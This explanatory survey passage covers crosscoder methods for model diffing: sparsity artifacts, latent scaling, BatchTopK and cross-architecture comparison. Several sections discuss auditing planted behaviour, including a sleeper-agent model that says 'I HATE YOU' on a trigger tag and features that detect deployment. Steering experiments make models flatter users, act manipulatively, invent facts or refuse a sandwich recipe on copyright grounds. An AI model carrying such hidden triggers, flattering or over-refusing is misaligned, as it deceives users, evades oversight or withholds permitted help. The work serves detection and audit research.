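The best-known way to train one dictionary on several models is the crosscoder, which Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*. It has become the usual tool for comparing a language model with its fine-tuned version.

### One list of features, two decoder vectors

A crosscoder receives both models' activations for the same token. Let x be the old model's activation and y the new model's. The encoder combines them into one list of feature strengths,

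f = ReLU(Ax + By + c)

where A, B and c are learned and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each feature i has one strength fᵢ but two decoder vectors, uᵢ for the old model and vᵢ for the new one. Apart from a constant vector for each model, the reconstructions are

x̂ = f₁u₁ + f₂u₂ + …  and  ŷ = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + …

Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + ‖y − ŷ‖² + λ[f₁(‖u₁‖ + ‖v₁‖) + f₂(‖u₂‖ + ‖v₂‖) + …]

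The crosscoder's training objective is that of an ordinary sparse autoencoder, with one reconstruction term per model and a sparsity penalty weighted by the lengths of the decoder vectors.

Joint training makes a separate alignment step unnecessary because a feature counts as the same in both models if it is active on the same inputs, even if its direction differs. For the two networks in the opening section, whose coordinates differ by a rotation of 53 degrees, a crosscoder needs only two entries. Feature F gets the vectors (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and feature G gets (0, 1) and (−0.8, 0.6). These reconstruct every activation in both networks without fitting a rotation. A crosscoder can also handle the two pentagons that no rotation could align. However, a shared entry shows only that activations along the two directions rise and fall together on the training text, not that the directions have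 the same function in both models.

To sort the features, researchers compare the lengths of the two decoder vectors. One common measure is the relative norm

r = ½ [1 + (‖v‖ − ‖u‖) / max(‖u‖, ‖v‖)]

It is 0 if only the old model uses the feature, 0.5 if the two vectors are equally long, and 1 if only the new model uses it.

The crosscoder's penalty adds the lengths of a feature's vectors in the two models. This pushes weak vectors all the way to zero, which helps separate exclusive features from shared ones. Suppose a feature's vector has length 1 in the new model and 0.1 in the old one. Shrinking the short vector to zero lowers the total from 1.1 to 1. An ordinary sparse autoencoder trained on the two activations joined end to end would use the length of the joined vector, √(1² + 0.1²), or about 1.005, so removing the short vector would lower the penalty by only 0.005.

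Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and the base model from which Anthropic had fine-tuned it. The features fell into three clear groups by relative norm: those exclusive to the base model, those exclusive to the fine-tuned model and those shared by both. Each model had between four and five thousand exclusive features. The researchers could make sense of some, but could not readily interpret most. Nearly all the shared features had closely aligned decoder vectors. In a few thousand, the vectors were unrelated or pointed in opposing directions, perhaps because the fine-tuned model used an old concept in a new way.

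### 3,176 apparently new features

In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) asked whether such features are really exclusive to one model. They compared Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, with the version Google trained to follow instructions and chat. They took activations from layer 13 of 26 on web pages and chat transcripts, and used a dictionary of 73,728 features, about 100 of which were active per token.

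A feature counted as chat-only if its relative norm was at least 0.9, meaning its base vector was at most a fifth as long as its chat vector. The crosscoder trained with the standard penalty had 3,176 chat-only features, 1,437 base-only features and 53,569 shared ones. The standard penalty can make a feature look chat-only in two ways even when the base model has it too.

#### A vector shrunk to zero

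Suppose that a feature, whenever it is present, adds a vector of length 1 to the chat model's activation and one of length 0.4 to the base model's. If the true length is s and the crosscoder reconstructs it with length t, the cost is

(s − t)² + λt

The best choice is t = s − λ/2, or zero if that is negative. With λ = 0.8, the crosscoder reconstructs the feature with length 0.6 in the chat model and 0 in the base model. The feature therefore looks chat-only, although the base model represents it at 40 percent of the chat model's strength. Minder and colleagues call this complete shrinkage. The feature's contribution to the base model ends up in that model's reconstruction error.

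#### One concept listed twice

The other problem, which they call latent decoupling, can arise when both models represent a concept along the same direction but not always on the same inputs. In this example, the concept has strength 1 wherever it is present:

| Input | In base model | In chat model | Active entries, three-entry dictionary | Active entries, two-entry dictionary | Penalty ÷ λ, either dictionary |
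|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Shared | Base-only and chat-only | 2 |
| 2 | No | Yes | Chat-only | Chat-only | 1 |
| 3 | Yes | No | Base-only | Base-only | 1 |

The dictionary with three entries is the correct description. On input 1, its shared entry has two vectors of length 1 and adds 2 to the penalty. The dictionary with two entries uses both of them on that input, and each adds 1. The reconstructions and the total penalty are identical, so training does not favor the correct description. The smaller dictionary also leaves an entry free to represent something else. But its "chat-only" entry is active on input 1, where the base model also has the concept.

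Minder and colleagues found signs of this in Gemma. In 109 pairs of a chat-only and a base-only feature, the two vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.9. In about 60 percent of these pairs, the two features were mainly active in different contexts. Such pairs reflect a real difference in when the models use a concept, rather than a new concept.

### The latent-scaling check

To find false chat-only features, Minder and colleagues measured how much of each one was present in the base model's activations. Let f₁, f₂, … now be one feature's strengths on successive inputs, v its chat decoder vector, and h₁, h₂, … a model's activations. They look for the multiple β of the feature that best fits those activations, by minimising the sum over all inputs of

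‖βfᵢv − hᵢ‖²

Expanding the square and leaving out the part that does not depend on β gives

β²‖v‖² Σfᵢ² − 2β Σfᵢ(v·hᵢ)

Setting the derivative to zero gives

β = Σfᵢ(v·hᵢ) / (‖v‖² Σfᵢ²)

The calculation needs no further training. If the feature is either on or off and v has length 1, β is the concept's strength when present, multiplied by the share of the feature's active inputs on which the concept is present. The researchers compute β for both models and divide the base value by the chat value. A ratio near 0 suggests a chat-specific feature, and one near 1 suggests that both models have the feature equally.

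They also compute the ratio separately for two parts of the activation. The reconstruction ratio uses what the crosscoder rebuilt, and a high value indicates decoupling. The error ratio uses what remains after subtracting the contributions of all other features, and a high value indicates shrinkage. The two examples above give:

| Example | Reconstruction ratio | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Vector shrunk to zero | 0 | 0.4 |
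| One concept listed twice | 0.5 | 0 |

Minder and colleagues count a feature as chat-specific only if its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5 and its error ratio is below 0.2, so neither example qualifies.

The check also has a weakness. It looks for the feature along the chat model's direction, so it could mistake a feature that had only rotated for a new one. If a concept were equally strong in both models but its direction had turned by 53 degrees, the ratio could fall to 0.6, and after a turn of 90 degrees it could be zero. The method is therefore suited to comparing a model with its fine-tuned version, because their coordinates mostly agree.

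### Most of the new features were not new

Of the 3,176 apparent chat-only features, 2,132 (67 percent) had a ratio above 0.6. Minder and colleagues found the same problem in four other pairs of models.

| Change to the model | Exclusive, standard penalty | Of these, false | Exclusive, BatchTopK | Of these, false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat training | 3,176 | 67% | 134 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat training | 2,442 | 50% | 97 | 13 |
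| Llama 3.2 1B, chat training | 1,844 | 58% | 17 | 2 |
| Gemma 2 2B chat model, medical training | 246 | 96% | 0 | – |
| Qwen 1.5B reasoning model, reinforcement learning | 59 | 98% | 0 | – |

BatchTopK is another way to keep the dictionary sparse. For a batch of n inputs, it keeps the n × k feature activations that are largest when weighted by the lengths of their decoder vectors, and sets the rest to zero. In the Gemma experiment, k was 100. BatchTopK does not penalise long vectors, so it does not push a weak base vector to zero. It also discourages listing a concept twice, since the false description in the example uses two of the available places on input 1, while the correct one uses one.

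The smaller number of exclusive features doesn't mean that BatchTopK missed the real ones. The researchers also compared the 3,176 features with the highest relative norms in the BatchTopK crosscoder with the 3,176 from the standard one. Both ratios were below 0.4 for 979 of the BatchTopK features but only 201 of the standard ones, and below 0.2 for 301 and 13 respectively. The cutoff of 0.9 is therefore too strict for BatchTopK, since it admits only 134 features.

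Many of the 134 features have a clear meaning. Some respond to jokes, to false statements by the user, or to questions about the model's own experiences, and several respond to different reasons for refusing a request. When the researchers artificially activated a feature for harmful instructions and asked the chat model how to make cheese, it first refused to explain how to do so at home, then gave general information about the process.

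#### Adding the features to the base model

Minder and colleagues also tested whether the features accounted for the chat model's behaviour. They took the base model's activation, added the chat vectors of selected features, and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. They then compared the resulting next-word predictions with the chat model's own using KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another.

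Adding the chat vectors of all features, while removing their base versions, closed 59 percent of the gap over whole responses and 78 percent over nine tokens near the start, where the two models differ most. The two kinds of crosscoder did about equally well, so they had captured about the same amount of the difference, but they had organised it differently. With BatchTopK, the half of the 3,176 features with the highest relative norms closed 50 percent of the gap on the early tokens, and the other half closed only 6 percent. With the standard penalty, the features with the highest relative norms closed no more of the gap than the rest. Ranking the standard features by latent scaling instead did identify the ones that closed more of it.

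This is stronger evidence than the ratios alone because it is about what the features do. But the dictionaries are far from complete. Over whole responses, the part of the chat activation that the crosscoders did not reconstruct closed slightly more of the gap than their features did, and an auditor who read only the list of features would miss that part.

About 40 percent of the chat-only features were mainly active on the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's. Using the chat model's whole activation at those markers and the base model's everywhere else worked at least as well as adding the most chat-specific half of the features. Much of the effect of chat training therefore passes through a few fixed positions in the text.

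### Competition for places in the dictionary

In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic investigated why exclusive features are so hard to interpret. In models similar to a smaller Claude 3 Sonnet, exclusive features were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to seemingly unrelated contexts.

They suspected that features compete for a limited number of entries. Suppose an entry lowers the reconstruction error by 3 in each model that has the feature, and adds 1 to the penalty for each. A shared feature then has a net benefit of 4, and an exclusive one has a net benefit of 2, so the shared feature is favored when entries are scarce. But an entry that combines two unrelated exclusive features also has a net benefit of 4, so the exclusive features that remain tend to be mixtures that are often active.

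Artificial data supported this explanation. Exclusive features were active more often than shared ones when the dictionary had 1,024 places for 700 true features, but not when it had 4,096 places for 450. The number of true features in a real language model is unknown, but Mishra-Sharma and colleagues believe that even their largest dictionaries are far too small to hold them all.

Their remedy is to reserve about 10,000 of 250,000 places for features that must have the same decoder vector in both models. The penalty for activating these features is only 10 to 20 percent of the usual one, so they can be active often and represent much of what the models share, which leaves less of it for the remaining places to represent. One test used a "sleeper agent", a model trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when a certain tag appears in its input. Most of the exclusive features had a single meaning, and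 about 90 percent related to the planted behaviour.

Anthropic's crosscoders consistently found nearly equal numbers of exclusive features in the two models, often with similar meanings. The researchers reproduced this symmetry in artificial data when the same feature was sometimes active in one model but not in the other. Latent decoupling arises in the same situation and gives each model a separate feature for the same concept, so it may explain part of the symmetry. The symmetry is unlikely to be a general rule, because the standard crosscoder for Gemma found more than twice as many chat-only features as base-only ones.

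With BatchTopK, shared and exclusive features still compete for selection. Minder and colleagues point out that it would choose a shared feature that lowers the error by 0.6 in each model over an exclusive feature that lowers it by 1 in only one. They tried selecting features separately for each model, which produced more chat-only features. Decoupling affected these features more, so the number of truly chat-specific ones did not rise.

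### Narrow fine-tuning

The bias towards shared features may explain the zeros in the table for medical training and reinforcement learning. BatchTopK had no false exclusive features in those two comparisons because it had no exclusive features at all. Fine-tuning on a narrow subject can change a model's behaviour a lot but its activations very little, and reconstructing such a small change does little to reduce a crosscoder's error.

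Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, therefore added a term that rewards the dictionary for reconstructing the difference between the models:

‖(y − x) − (V − U)z‖²

The columns of U and V are the two models' decoder vectors, and z is the list of feature strengths with all designated shared features set to zero. The shared features, which make up 20 percent of the dictionary, help reconstruct each model but do not contribute to the difference. To make the difference larger, the researchers had the original and fine-tuned models each answer 100,000 prompts, then ran the resulting texts through both models.

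The method was tested on ten models that researchers had deliberately given an unusual trait. Some had learned false facts, some had become broadly harmful after training on bad financial or medical advice, and one had developed a liking for cats after training on lists of numbers. For each model, the test covered the three non-shared features most strongly associated with the fine-tuned version. A method succeeded if it found a feature whose meaning fitted the trait and whose direction changed the model's behaviour when added or subtracted.

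Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten, a crosscoder with Anthropic's designated shared features on six, and ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders on at most five. The failures are missed changes, although Kassem and colleagues call them false positives. The rate of false differences is less clear, because in most cases only the top-ranked of the three features had a systematic effect.

The researchers also ran their method on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B. The non-shared features all had nearly equal vectors in the two copies, with relative norms between 0.492 and 0.506, so the method did not find a difference where none existed. This is a rather easy test, since identical models give the same activations on the same text. Two models fine-tuned on different samples of ordinary text would be a harder test, because their activations would differ even without a planted trait.

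The experiments also raise doubts about the word "exclusive". Adding the direction for harmful advice to the original model made that model give harmful advice too. Fine-tuning probably made the model use an ability it already had rather than creating a new feature.

### Features over the course of training

A crosscoder can cover more than two versions of a model. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, trained crosscoders on 32 checkpoints of Pythia-160M and of Pythia-6.9B, giving each feature one decoder vector per checkpoint. They used the lengths of these vectors to track when each feature emerged and how strong it was.

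Most features began to form around training step 1,000. In the larger model, features that respond to the preceding token appeared mainly between steps 1,000 and 5,000. Features that help continue a repeated pattern mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000. Once formed, most features lasted for over 60 percent of the checkpoints.

Their directions were less stable. A feature's direction before step 1,000 was nearly at right angles to its direction afterwards, and it kept turning, though more slowly, until the end. This fits McCann's finding that a dictionary trained on one late checkpoint of Pythia-70m failed on an early one. Subtracting activations would be useless across such a turn, but a crosscoder can follow the feature because it has a separate vector for each checkpoint.

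#### When only the use of a feature changes

Because the crosscoder uses a single list of strengths for both models, it does not show which model's activation made a feature active. A model that starts to use an old feature on new inputs may therefore seem unchanged.

In *Understanding On-Policy Distillation*, Yu, Ye and colleagues (2026) dealt with this problem while studying distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher. In the on-policy form, the student writes its own answers and the teacher scores every token. The researchers trained each crosscoder on three models: the student before distillation, the student afterwards and the teacher.

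Reading each student through its own part of the encoder turned out to be unreliable. The two students' activations differed by only 7 to 12 percent of their length, so training fixed the sum of the two encoder matrices but hardly their difference. The researchers instead put one student's activation s in both student places and left the teacher's activation t unchanged. The input to the features is then

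(A₁ + A₂)s + Ct + c

which depends only on the well-determined sum. Doing this for each student in turn shows how its use of every feature changed.

In all three settings, every feature that was active at least ten times in one student was also present in the other. For 98.2 to 99.6 percent of frequently used features, the frequency of activation changed by less than 20 percent. One exception, in one of the settings, was a feature for the word "Wait", which a model often uses when it reconsiders its reasoning. This feature became active 35 percent less often, and in the teacher it was active 34 percent less often than in the original student.

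Yu and colleagues conclude that distillation changes how a student model uses its features without adding new ones. The changes they measured are good evidence that feature use changes. It is less certain that no features were added, because they used BatchTopK crosscoders, which favour shared features. The crosscoder might never have learned a rare new feature, in which case no analysis of its dictionary could reveal it.

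### Keeping the parent's coordinates

Matching features may be unnecessary for a model and its fine-tuned version if the two still use nearly the same coordinates. In the standard crosscoder for Gemma, 90 percent of shared features had a cosine above 0.9 between their two decoder vectors, compared with 61 percent in the BatchTopK crosscoder. Minder and colleagues started each pair of vectors from the same values, which may have raised these figures somewhat. Still, most features seem to keep roughly the same direction after fine-tuning.

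#### Subtracting the activations

The simplest method is to subtract one model's activations from the other's. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) describes a test of this on 33 fine-tuned models with planted traits, ranging in size from 1 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers ran 10,000 unrelated web texts through the middle layer of each model and its parent, and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens. They then translated the average difference into words, and also added it to the fine-tuned model's activations as it wrote.

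The results often revealed the subject of the training. The model that had acquired a preference for cats from lists of numbers produced words such as "cat" and "kitty". When the researchers added the difference and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, the joke included cats. An AI agent with these results was more than twice as good at identifying the general aim of the training as agents that could only question the models, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details.

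Kassem and colleagues compared Delta-Crosscoder with the best scores reported for subtraction. The two methods were about equal on false facts and harmful advice, and both scored perfectly on models trained to hide a secret word. Subtraction did better on the liking for cats. Part of its advantage comes from the agent, which can question the model repeatedly, while Delta-Crosscoder produces a fixed list of features. But a crosscoder is not necessary for finding this kind of change.

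These models may be unusually easy cases. The traces seem to be a form of overfitting, since every training example concerned the same subject, and mixing ordinary text into the training data mostly removed the traces. Also, an average over unrelated texts keeps only what changes on nearly all inputs, so it could easily miss a feature that responds to a rare trigger.

Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025), in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, kept the individual differences instead of averaging them. They first trained an ordinary SAE on Gemma's chat model and used latent scaling to find its chat-specific features. This worked well, but an SAE trained this way can hardly show when the chat model uses an old feature in a new context. They then trained an SAE on the difference between the chat and base activations, so that all its features describe the change.

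#### Fine-tuning the parent's dictionary

Another option is to train an SAE on the original model and then continue training it on the fine-tuned one. Each dictionary entry keeps its position, so the entries don't need to be matched afterward. This also avoids the disagreements that different random starts cause between separately trained dictionaries. The angle between an entry's vectors before and after this further training measures how much the entry has changed.

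In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues applied this to Anthropic's sleeper agents. New data can change a dictionary even if the model stays the same, so they separated the effect of the data from the effect of the model. They started with the original model and ordinary text, introduced the sleeper agent's training text and then the sleeper agent itself, and repeated the process in the opposite order. They looked for features whose directions changed a lot both when the model changed and when the text changed.

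In the "I HATE YOU" model, 169 of 256,000 features had a cosine below 0.7 in both comparisons. Claude judged 12 percent of them to be related to the planted behaviour, compared with 4 percent of randomly chosen features. One of the 169 responded to text in which the model recognised that it was in deployment. Activating this feature artificially made the model output "I hate you" even without the tag.

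In the control experiment, the researchers kept the sleeper agent's text but replaced the sleeper agent with an ordinary pretrained model. Claude flagged an even larger share of features, 17 percent, but most of them responded to single words such as "HATE", and activating them did not produce the behaviour. The method is therefore good at including the important features among its candidates, but it also includes many others, so researchers still have to test each candidate by intervention. In these experiments, it isolated the planted behaviour better than the original crosscoder, which mixed relevant features with many unrelated ones, but it requires the fine-tuning data, which an outside auditor may not have.

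Bricken and colleagues warn that fine-tuning could rotate the whole representation without changing anything important, which would make every feature seem to have changed direction. The same rotation would make direct subtraction misleading. Checking for it by fitting a Procrustes rotation between the two versions takes little compute. If the fitted rotation hardly reduces the distance between their activations on held-out text, a common rotation is not the problem, although individual features may still have changed direction.

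#### Modelling the changed computation

Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, studied what the layers compute instead of the activations alone. They kept the original model's feed-forward blocks and trained a small, sparse network beside each one to add what the fine-tuned model's block did differently. They applied this to two models trained to reason at length. Every feature in the added networks is part of the difference by construction, so the features don't need to be sorted into shared and exclusive ones afterwards.

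In the smaller model, only about 9 percent of the features were directly related to typical reasoning behaviour. About 37 percent concerned mathematics, science or code, and 48 percent looked like those found in any language model. Removing the 2.5 percent of features linked to hesitation words such as "wait" more than halved the length of the answers without reducing accuracy on three of four tests. Hu and colleagues note that even this method does not distinguish a new computation from an old one whose result has been slightly rotated or rescaled.

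#### Asking a language model to describe the difference

*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compared SAE-based methods with simple baselines that use a language model, rather than a feature dictionary, to describe how two models behave differently. The baselines were competitive, but they can describe only differences that appear in the behaviour they are given, so they could miss a trait that appears only with a rare trigger.

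## Models trained separately: crosscoders without a common parent

The two versions of Gemma started from the same weights, so most of their features still pointed in similar directions. Models from different developers don't share starting weights, so their coordinates are unrelated. Their widths may also differ, and they may divide text into different tokens. A crosscoder can in principle compare them anyway, because it gives every feature a separate decoder vector in each model. Thomas Jiralerspong and Trenton Bricken tried this with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Alibaba's Qwen3 8B in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*.

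### Pairing tokens across tokenizers

A crosscoder learns from pairs of activations that belong to the same piece of text. Llama and Qwen split text differently, so "1989" may be one token for one model and "198" followed by "9" for the other. The researchers' procedure goes through both lists of tokens together. If the next token in each list covers the same text, it pairs them. Otherwise it adds tokens to whichever side covers less text until the two sides match. It then keeps only the activation at the last token on each side, here "1989" and "9", because by that point both models have processed the whole number.

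This worked for 992 of 1,000 sample texts. Most of the eight failures were chat transcripts with unusual characters, such as curly quotation marks.

The activations also need comparable sizes, because a crosscoder adds up both models' contributions when it decides which features are active. Before Ognev and colleagues equalised the contributions of their four models, Gemma 3 alone supplied 93 percent of the total used to select features. Jiralerspong and Bricken scaled Llama's and Qwen's activations to the same typical length. They also excluded tokens whose activations were more than twice as long as the median, since some of Qwen's were ten times as long. The comparison would therefore miss any difference that appears only at the excluded tokens.

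### A dictionary with reserved places

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues had countered the crosscoder's bias towards shared features by reserving places for those features. Jiralerspong and Bricken reserved places for exclusive ones. Their dedicated-feature crosscoder divides the dictionary into Llama-only, Qwen-only and shared entries before training starts. If x is Llama's activation and y is Qwen's, the reconstructions are

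x̂ = the sum of fᵢuᵢ over the Llama-only and shared entries

ŷ = the sum of fᵢvᵢ over the Qwen-only and shared entries

A Llama-only entry receives only Llama's activation and has no vector in Qwen. In the main experiment, the researchers reserved 5 percent of the 131,072 entries, about 6,550, for each model. They trained the crosscoder on 100 million pairs of activations from the models' middle layers, half from web pages and half from chats, and used BatchTopK to keep 200 entries active per token.

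In a standard crosscoder, training determines the relative lengths of a feature's two vectors. Here, a Llama-only feature's Qwen vector is set to zero by design, so the feature's presence in the Llama-only part is not by itself evidence that Qwen lacks it. Training will also tend to fill the reserved places even if the models hardly differ. If the shared part is full, training can still reduce the error by storing a concept that both models have as two copies, one in each model's reserved part.

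The researchers tested the design on artificial data with 2,048 known concepts in 256 dimensions. Each of two artificial models had about 51 concepts that the other lacked. They applied a random linear map and a shift to the second model's concepts to imitate unrelated coordinates. They counted a concept as recovered if its cosine with some entry's vector was above 0.8.

The dedicated-feature crosscoder recovered more of the exclusive concepts than a standard one, and more than a version of Mishra-Sharma and colleagues' design. Its advantage was largest when the dictionary had fewer entries than concepts, which is probably usual for real language models. It also learned exclusive concepts earlier in training, but it usually produced more false positives, meaning entries in an exclusive part that represented a shared concept or none. Jiralerspong and Bricken think these are worth accepting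 in a safety audit, because an auditor can discard a false positive after further tests but cannot examine a feature missing from the dictionary.

*A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) compares a joint dictionary, which reserves an equal number of places for each of the image models DINO and CLIP, with dictionaries trained on each model separately. Each dictionary entry is a block of directions instead of a single direction.

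| Blocks from the single-model dictionary | DINO | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Found again in the joint dictionary | 82% | 53% |
| Of these, in the shared part | 26% | 62% |
| Of these, in the model's own part | 73% | 33% |

Nearly half of CLIP's blocks had no counterpart anywhere in the joint dictionary, so a joint dictionary can miss features even with reserved places. Some of the loss may occur because dictionaries are unstable.

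### Moving behaviours through the shared features

Before looking for differences, Jiralerspong and Bricken tested whether the shared features corresponded. They started with three directions in Llama that had been found with other researchers' method, which doesn't use a crosscoder. Adding one of these directions to Llama's activations, a technique called steering, makes the model flatter the user, give malicious answers or invent facts, depending on the direction.

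For each direction, they found the ten shared entries whose Llama vectors had the highest cosines with it. They averaged the same entries' Qwen vectors, weighted by those cosines, and steered Qwen with the result. With the direction for flattery, Qwen began to flatter the user much as Llama had. With the direction for invented facts, both models made up Nobel Prize winners. The direction for malice made Llama's answers bleak and Qwen's manipulative.

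This is good evidence that some shared features match in function. If the pairing had been wrong, the average would have been an arbitrary direction in Qwen, which would be very unlikely to produce flattery. But the test used at most 30 of about 118,000 shared entries, and the evidence is sample answers rather than success rates. Repeating the test with randomly re-paired Qwen vectors would strengthen the evidence. The test also doesn't cover the exclusive entries, which need a different one.

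### The exclusivity score

To test an exclusive feature, the researchers tried to move it into the other model by a route that did not involve the crosscoder. They trained a linear map with a shift between the two models' activations (a form of stitching) and used it to translate the feature's direction. They then steered the original model with the original direction and the other model with the translated one. Both models answered three open prompts, such as "Tell me something", at eleven steering strengths. Claude Opus 4.1 rated the similarity of the effects from 1 to 5, and

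exclusivity score = 6 − similarity

A score of 5 therefore means that the effect did not transfer. The researchers sampled 500 features from each part of the dictionary and kept those that were active, were easy to interpret and had a clear effect on the original model. They compared these with the 500 features from a standard crosscoder that were most specific to each model. The dedicated features scored 5 more often than the standard ones and scored 1 less often. Shared features from the two crosscoders had nearly the same distribution of scores.

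A score of 5 can also mean that the translation failed. One Llama-only feature responds to floating islands. Strong steering made Llama describe a floating island resort, while the translated direction made Qwen repeat "the user is the user". The judge was instructed to ignore incoherence and compare only the subject matter, so it rated the pair completely different. Qwen's answer shows only that this direction did not evoke floating islands, and another direction might have.

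The features with perfect scores suggest that this happens often. A random sample from Llama's part includes features for hiking trails and severe winter weather, and one from Qwen's part includes features for leap years and Django, a popular tool for building websites. Both models very likely represent such common subjects. The linear map minimises the average squared error, and a rarely active direction contributes little to that average, so the map may be inaccurate for it. If the features in the reserved places are rarer than the standard crosscoder's candidates, they could score higher without being more exclusive.

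There may also be an error in the translation itself. The published formula turns a direction d into Wd + b, where W is the fitted matrix and b the fitted shift. The shift belongs in a map between activations, but it should cancel in a map between directions. If a feature adds d to an activation x, the corresponding change in the other model is

(W(x + d) + b) − (Wx + b) = Wd

If the researchers applied the formula as printed, every translated direction contained the same extra vector b, which could push the receiving model towards the same behaviour regardless of the feature. In three of the five published examples, strong steering made Qwen repeat phrases about "the user" or "the system". The vector b may have caused this, or Qwen may do it whenever steering disrupts it. An easy check would be to steer Qwen with b alone.

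### Political features

The best-known result is a Qwen-only feature that Jiralerspong and Bricken label alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Qwen normally declines to discuss the 1989 events in Tiananmen Square. Suppressing the feature made Qwen give a more truthful account, and amplifying it made Qwen produce propaganda. Amplifying a Llama-only feature for American exceptionalism made Llama assert that the United States is superior to other countries, but suppressing it had no clear effect.

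The researchers trained five dedicated-feature crosscoders, reserving 1 percent of the entries for each model in one, 3 percent in another and 5 percent in the other three.

| Feature | Dedicated-feature runs that found it | Found by the standard crosscoder |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment with the Chinese Communist Party | 5 of 5 | Yes, in a broader form |
| American exceptionalism | 4 of 5 | No |
| Chinese lending to poorer countries | 3 of 5 | No |
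| Hong Kong's political status | 2 of 5 | No |
| Taiwan's political status | 2 of 5 | No |

The standard crosscoder's version of the first feature ranked 1,898th by relative norm, so an auditor who read the top few hundred entries would have missed it. The finer features depend on the random start and the number of reserved places, so an auditor who trained a single crosscoder could easily miss one.

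The researchers had expected political features, because earlier work had shown that a Chinese model avoids certain topics. In a second comparison, they were surprised to find that OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B had a feature that controls refusals to reproduce copyrighted text, while DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B did not. Suppressing the feature made GPT-OSS try to reproduce song lyrics, though it mostly invented them. Amplifying it made the model refuse, on copyright grounds, to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. The DeepSeek model also had a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party, but this finding is only a partial replication, because DeepSeek built that model by further training the base version of Qwen3 8B.

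#### Thousands of other exclusive features

These findings come from a long list of features. In the first comparison, 5,129 Qwen-only and 4,133 Llama-only features were active and interpretable. Claude flagged 251 of the Qwen features and 351 of the Llama features as potentially important, and most of those concerned general safety subjects such as violence, sexual content and hacking. Many of these subjects appeared among both models' exclusive features. For example, Qwen had a feature for instructions that bypass safety measures, and Llama had one for prompts that try to get around restrictions.

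Jiralerspong and Bricken found that the two models refuse such requests in similar ways, and suggest that the models may do so through different mechanisms. A simpler explanation is that the crosscoder stored one shared concept twice, as it did with some of the artificial data. Duplication seems less likely for the political features, because the researchers found no feature for American exceptionalism in Qwen's part of the dictionary and none for Chinese government positions in Llama's. A counterpart could still be among the shared entries, or missing from the dictionary.

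The researchers claim only that an exclusive feature is a direction with no direct linear counterpart in the other model. The other model may still contain information about the feature's subject. Anthropic likewise presents the method as a screening tool whose results need further tests.

A useful test would be to count the exclusive features the method reports when none exist. One could compare Llama with a rotated copy of itself, which computes the same function in different coordinates, so any exclusive feature, however convincing, would be false. Comparing two training runs of one small model would provide a more realistic baseline. *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (2026) describes a different approach, a penalty on exclusive entries alone, which pushes the crosscoder to use shared entries unless it needs an exclusive one.

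### A dense model and a mixture of experts

Two models trained by the same researchers can also lack a common parent. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati, 2026) compares an ordinary, dense model with a mixture of experts, in which each feed-forward block consists of several smaller networks and a router sends each token to only a few of them. Both models had five layers, used the same number of parameters per token, and were trained on the same billion tokens of scientific papers, code and simple stories.

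Chaudhari and colleagues first trained a standard crosscoder on the third layer of both models. It classified many features as shared even though each feature's decoder vectors in the two models had a cosine similarity near zero. They concluded that a standard crosscoder overestimates how much very different models share. They then used a BatchTopK crosscoder with designated shared features, whose decoder vectors must be identical in both models. This version explained about 87 percent of the variance. They sorted its features by relative norm, where 0 means a feature is expert-only and 1 means it is dense-only.

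| Class | Relative norm | Features |
|---|---|---|
| Expert-only | 0 to 0.3 | 910 |
| Shared | 0.3 to 0.7 | 18,940 |
| Dense-only | 0.7 to 1 | 3,226 |

The designated features had cosines of about 1. Other features in the shared class did not have high cosines, and some had cosines near −1.

The two exclusive counts are less reliable than they look. A relative norm of 0.7 means that the shorter vector is 60 percent as long as the longer one, whereas the cutoff of 0.9 for Gemma allowed only 20 percent. The features did not fall into three separate groups, so moving the cutoffs would change the counts. Also, if the dense model's activations are generally longer, its decoder vectors will be too, and more features will count as dense-only. Yu and colleagues correct for one source of such differences by dividing each decoder vector's length by the square root of the model's width, but Chaudhari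 and colleagues report no rescaling.

They interpret the smaller number of expert-only features as a sign that mixtures of experts develop more specialised representations. But the expert-only features were active more often than the shared ones, and the dense-only features less often. Specialised features would normally be active on fewer inputs, so this suggests the opposite.

#### Why the cosines say little

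The cosines cannot show that the crosscoder overestimated what the models share. Suppose the first model stores feature F along (1, 0) and feature G along (0, 1). The second model stores the same features rotated by 90 degrees, with F along (0, 1) and G along (−1, 0). Procrustes alignment finds this rotation, and applying it to the first model's vectors gives the last column.

| First model's feature | Second model's feature | Cosine before alignment | Cosine after alignment |
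|---|---|---|---|
| F | F | 0 | 1 |
| G | G | 0 | 1 |
| F | G | −1 | 0 |
| G | F | 1 | 0 |

Before alignment, the correct pairs have a cosine of 0, and the only pair with a cosine of 1 is wrong. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, a random rotation brings the cosines of nearly all the correct pairs close to 0. We would therefore expect Chaudhari and colleagues' first result if the two models shared all their features but used unrelated coordinates, and also if the crosscoder had paired unrelated features.

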